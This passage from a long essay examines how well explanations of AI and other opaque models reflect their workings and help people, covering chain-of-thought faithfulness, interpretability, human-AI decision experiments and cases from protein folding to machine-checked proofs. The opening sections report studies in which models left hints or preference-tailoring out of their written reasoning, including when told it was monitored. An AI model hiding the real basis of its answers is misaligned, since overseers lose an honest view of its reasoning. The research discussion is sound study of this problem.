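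Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. People who see only the final answer may therefore get a much less complete account than a developer who can read the reasoning.

A test on newer models put the cue where it might appear in real work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, then asked for advice on a related matter, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had returned. It was either a plain summary or raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preference.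 Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

In all 15 models, including some of the largest with public weights, this appeared in the reasoning less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when the evidence was raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make it appear more often. Gema and colleagues also had another model try to detect tailored answers. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added at most 0.02.

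Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

Training can make the problem worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned through ordinary training to exploit hints in arithmetic problems while rarely mentioning them, though mentions were substantially more frequent with four modified kinds of training. Written reasoning may also become less available if models learn to solve hard problems without writing out their steps.

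Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network, so reasoning that omits the hint might still describe other steps correctly. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also generated many responses to each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90%. Generating more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention when hints were hidden in formatting or data tags.

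The distinction is fair, and it matters to an engineer who can generate many responses. It is less reassuring to someone who receives only one, because the omitted reason may be the one she would have objected to. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treat it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava also want additional checks, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

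### Adding 36 and 59

One such check is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found patterns of activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these affect one another. Researchers could then test a suspected step by altering it. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but it answered "Sacramento" after they replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California.

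They used this method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

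The schoolbook account justifies the answer of 95, since anyone can follow it and check the result. But it is false as an explanation of how the model got there, much like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings. The model also gave the account after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the calculation, so this case alone doesn't show that chains of thought are unfaithful.

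The researchers found examples of both kinds. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, they could see it computing the square root of 64 internally, as the text said. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, the text sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote down intermediate steps that would lead to it.

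A missing trace is only weak evidence, because the method captures a fraction of the model's computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words also took people a few hours. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and also found something very unlike carrying. They propose that these models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, like moving the hand of a clock.

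### Criteria for robust explanations

Outside such experiments, people usually don't know the correct explanation and have nothing to compare a given one with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose looking for consistency instead. Each method should first be robust by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. If E(*a*) is the explanation of case *a*, this means roughly that

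- if *a* and *b* differ by less than ε, then E(*a*) and E(*b*) differ by less than δ
- if *a* and *b* differ by more than ε′, then E(*a*) and E(*b*) differ by more than δ′

A case includes both the input and the output, and the context determines the tolerances. The same conditions can apply to whole models. Guided Backpropagation failed the second condition in 2018, when it gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Noise maps would pass the second condition but fail the first, so requiring both addresses one of the later objections to the 2018 checks.

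Schuster and Boge then require different methods with the same goal to agree about the same case, and not to agree when they explain different cases. Likewise, in experimental science, a result is more credible if instruments with different weaknesses all show it. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting on a prediction.

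Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are correct when the methods are more independent. LIME and SHAP both alter the inputs and rerun the model, so they might make some of the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that different methods agree about them. These networks may be easier to explain, or the methods may be making the same mistakes, and agreement alone is not enough to tell which.

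A method can also be consistently wrong. If it reported every attribution with the wrong sign, it would still give similar explanations for similar applicants and different ones for different applicants, and a second method with the same fault would give matching results. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, and say that researchers still have to measure how closely the two are related. Tests with planted cues would be one way to measure this, since the right answer is known.

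Suppose a method passes all these tests on the lender's model and correctly reports that missed payments lowered the applicant's score by three points compared with the average. This is good evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, but no evidence that the lender should have refused her. The tests compare explanations only with one another and with the model's behavior, not with her bank statements or with whether people like her repay. If the bank's record of her payments is wrong, a faithful explanation will accurately report the effect of the wrong record.

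## Experiments on how explanations change human judgment

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its output and still not help the person who reads it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give some people a system's advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one, then compare their decisions. Many of these experiments measure *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong advice.

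### Noticing a model's large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see exactly how it works. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot. Some people saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

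People who saw the simple model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added 700,000 dollars to the model's price, which was far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The reported statistics imply a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no clear difference in how far people departed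 from the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In their last experiment, they warned half the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the weights again did worse, by almost 0.4 standard deviations, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned. Seeing the weights also did no measurable harm in another experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

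These results are evidence against assuming that a readable model protects its users, but readability can still help people find errors. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it. The weights helped people looking for faults before anyone used the model, as with the pneumonia model and asthma, but didn't help people working through a series of routine cases.

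Clinicians also had trouble with a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. On average, they were right this often:

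| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the biased model's explanations to be obvious. The explanations showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the model.

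The explanations may have improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be harmful or moderately helpful. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points below their accuracy without AI. The study is good evidence that these explanations did not protect clinicians enough from the biased model. It is weaker evidence for Ghassemi and colleagues' claim that explanations can falsely reassure doctors, since the clinicians did no worse with explanations than without.

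### How accurate people and systems are together

A person and an AI working together could be more accurate than either alone if each catches some of the other's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this on three tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Online workers judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each condition. One group saw the AI's answer and its *confidence*, its estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Other groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted words or short written arguments.

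For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Explanations written by a person had no clear advantage over the AI's own, so better wording alone might not solve the problem. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

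Almost any persuasive explanation will look useful in an experiment that includes only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it used only cases in which the advice was right and acknowledges this as a limitation.

Specialists may not gain much from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

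Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

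Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended a good deal on which was better to begin with. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right about 73% of the time, people about 55%, and the two together about 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

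Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference based on whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence. They concluded that researchers might do better to study other factors, such as how people and AI divide the work. Their comparison is less direct than Bansal and colleagues' experiment because the studies they compared differed in many other ways. An average effect near zero could also mean that explanations helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

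Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later used AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was greater in studies where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

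That could mean newer explanations are more useful, but there are other possibilities. If an AI is better than people at a task, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their results, even an explanation that doesn't help them spot errors. Studies with explanations may also have used easier tasks or better systems. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and call for controlled experiments.

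### When explanations make checking cheap

Some explanations do reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. In a simplified version of their account, suppose that checking always reveals and corrects a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile if

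*c* < (1 − *a*) × *V*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *V* is the value of a right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, following it blindly loses 10 cents per question on average. Someone who values her time at one cent a second should check if it takes less than 10 seconds, and otherwise just accept the answer. An explanation that cuts the time from 30 seconds to 5 would change her decision, but one that cuts it to 20 would not.

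The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid people more for correct answers.

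This account explains several of the disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking a written argument about a reading passage can take as much effort as reading the passage. The formula also implies that people will check a more accurate system less, which may be why the recruiters in an earlier experiment did worse with the better of two AI systems.

It fits the apartments less well, since anyone could quickly check the model's sum. The sum was correct, but people had to notice that nobody would pay so much for a third bathroom, and the weights did not make that easier to see. An explanation seems to help when it makes the *answer*, and not only the model's calculation, easier to check, as a line drawn through a maze does.

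Loan predictions are harder to check than maze solutions. If an explanation says that an applicant missed two payments, a loan officer can compare this with the bank's records in a few minutes, but she can't check whether the applicant will repay. So explanations might help her catch wrong records much more than wrong predictions.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which measures like this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so asking users which explanations they prefer may be a poor way to choose between them.

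### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain any answer in fluent prose that may be hard to check. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues that compared such explanations with other kinds of help. People who read the model's explanation caught 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who instead saw its estimate of the probability that it was right caught 37.5%.

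The first version of their paper called this pattern a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version, from August 2026, reports that the differences among the four kinds of help it compared were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). If all four were equally good, differences this large would appear about 5.5% of the time by chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that prose explanations are worse, or that they are just as good. The revised paper concludes that no single kind of help works best for every task. SmarterArticles adds that explanations reliably raise people's confidence, but their effect on accuracy depends on whether readers can check them, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes.

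### Accepting an unfavourable decision

People on the receiving end of a decision may respond to explanations differently from the people who make it. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives these averages on seven-point scales:

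| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The effect on trust is large for such a small change, but the explanations may have persuaded people to accept the ruling without giving them good grounds for doing so.

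Persuasion seems to have played a considerable part. A general account of how an AI works is the same for everyone, so a person can't use it to find out whether the AI made a mistake in her case. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as an account of the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93 points. The general account might have given people some reason to think the process was reliable, but they would have needed its error rate to judge how reliable it was.

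The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. One of them, Marius Claudy, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. Respectful treatment is valuable in itself, and Grant and colleagues might say that courts owe people something like it. But a court can be respectful and still wrong, so a fall in appeals is not evidence that its rulings have improved. People who received explanations were still, on average, slightly more inclined to appeal than not to.

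Other experiments suggest that people's sense of fairness is easy to change. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people saw less of a difference in fairness between human and AI judges when the AI's rulings were interpretable. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people encountered policy decisions that went against their wishes. Those who explored other people's experiences of the issue saw the decisions as more legitimate. That may be reasonable for a collective decision, where other people's experiences are relevant, but it would be less so in a dispute about whether one applicant missed a payment.

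### Feeling that one understands

People also misjudge how well they understand things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a detailed, step-by-step account of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films, perhaps because people more easily notice when they cannot retell a story.

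Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP explanations. They reported in 2021 that the participants' sense of understanding also fell when the researchers examined it. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people whether an explanation was clear. For example, the 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations above LIME and another method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Such ratings are weaker evidence than the results of the apartment experiments, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict what the model would do.

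Because of this illusion, an applicant who is refused a loan and reads "income: −2" may feel that she understands the decision and not ask the question that would reveal a mistake. Asking her what the lender would have decided if her income had been higher would be a simple test of her understanding.

### What people want to be told

Most people say they want explanations, but many would give them up for accuracy. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported in 2022, from seven studies, that people valued interpretable AI most when stakes were high and resources scarce. But people tended to put accuracy first in these same situations when they had to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

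How much people value explanations also depends on what is being decided. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in Britain, in which members of the public heard evidence and discussed at length how to weigh accuracy against explanations. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses of AI, but thought explanations were at least as important for uses such as recruitment and criminal justice. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn how to do better in future, which is close to the argument for recourse. This difference seems sensible, since a patient and her doctor usually want the same thing, while an applicant and an employer may not.

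These participants were mostly judging decisions that someone else would face. People with direct experience may care more about practical help. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which presents a tool for reading court judgments, surveyed 34 people without legal training who had been through legal proceedings. Of these, 31 were willing to use an AI tool to help them read judgments, and 29 had received judgments longer than five pages. The sample was small and came from online communities, and the survey concerned courts rather than automated decisions. Still, it suggests that people can want help understanding an institution's reasons even when those reasons are given in full.

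### Short tasks and real decisions

Short experiments are good at isolating causes. Because the researchers randomly chose who saw the apartment model's weights, they can be fairly sure that seeing the weights caused the difference between the groups. They also knew the right answer to most questions, so they could count people's mistakes.

It is harder to know whether the results apply at work. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and finished in 13 minutes, whereas a loan officer may use one system for years and learn where it fails. She also has more to lose from a mistake, which should make her check more if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right. But she may be busier, and a long run of correct advice could make her careless. Laboratory results could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis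 that online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so the choice of participants may matter.

Experiments with professionals are more realistic but expensive, as *Prescribing a dose of transparency* points out, so they tend to be small. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians in four groups of 23 to 30. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only large differences. Jabbour and colleagues recruited many more clinicians, but through an online survey, where they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague.

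There is even less evidence about the people affected by automated decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how using AI to handle a case in the UK justice system affected the person concerned. The evaluations it reviewed were based mostly on the views of staff who operated the systems. A lender could start to fill this gap by randomly varying how much its refusal letters explain and having independent reviewers check a sample of refusals from each group. If the more detailed letters led to fewer appeals but just as many corrected mistakes, they would probably have given applicants good grounds for accepting sound decisions. If they also led to fewer corrected mistakes, they would have persuaded some applicants to accept wrongful refusals.

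## Cases from science and mathematics

In a few well-documented cases, scientists and mathematicians learned from opaque models partly through explanations of the models, but mostly through the experiments and proofs that followed.

### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

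A regular competition called CASP has tested predictions of protein structure since 1994. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how entrants predict the structures while other groups measure them, and independent assessors compare the results. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a total score of 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

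Decades of experiments had produced structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported confident structure predictions for 58%.

They have also used the predictions to make discoveries. In 2024 Victoria Deneke, Andrea Pauli and colleagues used a version of AlphaFold to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, joins two others known to be essential for fertilisation. The researchers then found that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile, and that the three proteins interact. AlphaFold supplied a hypothesis that people could state and test without having to explain how AlphaFold reached it, as one would expect from Duede's argument about discovery and justification.

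In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its folded shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes to try, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Biologists partly understand how proteins do this. Oily parts of the chain tend to turn inwards, away from water, and researchers have simulated the folding of some small proteins atom by atom. But they have no general account of what route a given protein takes as it folds, or how fast it does so.

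*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who wrote that AlphaFold "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins reveals which parts lie close together. This is good evidence about the protein's final shape, but not about how the protein folds into it.

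AlphaFold might still have learned some of the physics. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that it could estimate how plausible a proposed structure was without data from related proteins, which suggests that it had learned something like the forces that hold a protein together. The same year, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the intermediate steps of AlphaFold 2 and similar programs with experiments on folding. The steps contained some information about folding routes, but predicted them worse than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain. Boge and Mosig concluded in 2025 that AlphaFold had improved our knowledge of proteins' shapes, but not our understanding of why they fold as they do.

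They use scurvy to show what such an explanation can add to a method that already works. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed that lemons cure scurvy, and the British navy began to issue them to every sailor. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century because sailors had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody knew why these changes mattered until chemists identified vitamin C. Similarly, an account of folding might help biologists predict when AlphaFold will be wrong. For now they rely on the confidence score it attaches to each part of a structure.

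### A theorem about knots

In knot theory, an explanation of the model contributed more. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an *invariant* is a quantity that stays the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. Some invariants, such as a whole number called the *signature*, come from algebra. Others, such as the volume of the space around the knot, come from geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

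They explain their method with an easier problem. Suppose nobody knew how to get the number of faces of a solid with flat sides from its vertices, edges, volume and surface area. A network trained on many solids would predict the number well, which suggests that a rule exists. An attribution would then show that volume and surface area make no difference, and a mathematician might guess the rule:

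faces = edges − vertices + 2

For a cube, this gives 12 − 8 + 2 = 6.

A network predicted a knot's signature from its geometric invariants much better than chance. Using the gradient, the researchers found that three inputs affected the output most. All three describe the geometry close to the knot and come from two numbers, λ and μ. A second network that received only these inputs was about as accurate as the first. This was a useful check because it tested whether the three inputs contained the information needed to predict the signature, without relying on the gradient analysis being right.

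The mathematicians then combined the numbers into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which is the real part of λ/μ. They guessed that twice the signature differs from the slope by less than some fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large sets of knots supported the guess, but it was false, and they managed to construct knots that break it. They eventually proved a corrected version:

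|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* × vol(*K*) × inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature of the knot *K*, vol is the volume, *c* is a constant and inj measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. If a knot's slope is 40 and the right-hand side is 6, its signature must lie between 17 and 23.

The attribution supplied a shortlist, but not the slope or the correction. It couldn't have shown that the first guess was false, because the network had learned from knots on which the guess seemed to hold. Any understanding comes from the geometric meaning the mathematicians found for the slope, and from the proof. In a second problem, on the symmetries of permutations, attribution again drew attention to a pattern that people turned into a theorem. They also proposed a broader conjecture, which they had checked on about three million cases but couldn't prove.

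Pure mathematics suits this method unusually well. Researchers can generate as many examples as they like without measurement errors, hospital tags or selective records, and a proof settles whether a pattern is real.

### A class of antibiotics

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Felix Wong and colleagues used explanations to pick out a whole class of compounds in a search for antibiotics. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. About 1.3% were active against the bacterium. According to *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, they trained networks on these results and predicted the activity and toxicity of another 12,076,365.

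For the most promising candidates, the team searched for a *rationale*, a part of the molecule that the networks would score as active by itself. Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class. The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in these classes. One class worked against bacteria that resist the antibiotics methicillin or vancomycin, and reduced infections in mice.

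The explanations therefore helped chemists decide what to test, and the tests gave them a reason to believe the explanations. But the explanations did not show why the compounds kill bacteria. Further experiments suggested that the compounds stop bacteria from maintaining a difference in electrical charge and acidity across their membranes, which is the kind of mechanism biologists mean by an explanation.

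Researchers had already found an antibiotic candidate without explanations for a model's predictions. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds and discovered halicin, which works in a new way and has a structure unlike those of known antibiotics. Explanations are still useful because a chemist who knows which part of a molecule matters can keep it and vary the rest.

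In a 2025 project, an opaque model predicted how a drug works. Jonathan Stokes, Regina Barzilay and colleagues had found a compound, enterololin, that kills certain gut bacteria, and a program called DiffDock predicted which bacterial protein it attaches to. The researchers then grew bacteria that resisted the drug and found mutations in the genes for that protein. Nobody explained how DiffDock reached its prediction, but the mutations are good evidence that the prediction was correct.

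None of these compounds is yet an established treatment. Around 90% of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of human trials, according to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*.

### Four colours

In mathematics, people can be certain that a statement is true without understanding why. The first famous example was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that if some map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that any five-colour map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five colours, so a smallest one cannot exist. The checking took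 over 1,000 hours of computer time, and no person could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a proof at all. Mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can read it through and check it. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians in which a genius called Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then begins to announce others whose proofs are too long to check. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a reason. Tymoczko thought citing a computer was similar, although we have better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon. In his view, anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has to admit that mathematical knowledge can depend on something like an experiment.

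Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check that they have a proof, not part of what makes it one, so the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. His reply seems right about certainty, especially since Georges Gonthier had a computer verify every step of a later version of the proof in 2005. But many mathematicians objected instead that going through the arrangements one by one does not show why four colours are enough, a complaint that would apply even if a person checked them all by hand.

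### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises both problems on a much larger scale. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero, in 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

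A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading them would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years full time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program needed less than half an hour.

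The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Tymoczko's Martians relied on Simon's word alone, whereas a mistake here would have to get past every one of these programs.

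None of these checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks distilling its ideas will take years. By 25 November there was a version over 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* also confirmed. At 50 lines to a page, it would still fill about 1,500 pages in a language meant for computers, but a group of specialists could conceivably work through it.

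Readers may be tempted to rely on a summary in ordinary prose, which, like a post-hoc explanation, may not match what it is meant to explain. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, about the equations of fluid flow, which came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. They showed that the two proofs do not correspond, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one readers were following.

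A proof that people can read can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis. Masullo had written the draft without AI, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Digesting a counterexample

In July 2026 Alpöge had used another Anthropic model, Fable, to settle the Jacobian conjecture, with an answer that takes a few minutes to check. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are *locally* invertible, meaning that anyone who knows roughly what the input was can recover it exactly from the output. The conjecture was that every locally invertible map of this kind is also *globally* invertible, so that no two inputs give the same output.

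Fable's counterexample takes three numbers to three numbers. The third number of the output is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. It is also 0 for (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The other two output numbers also agree, so all three inputs give the same output and the map has no inverse. A longer but routine calculation confirms that the map is locally invertible.

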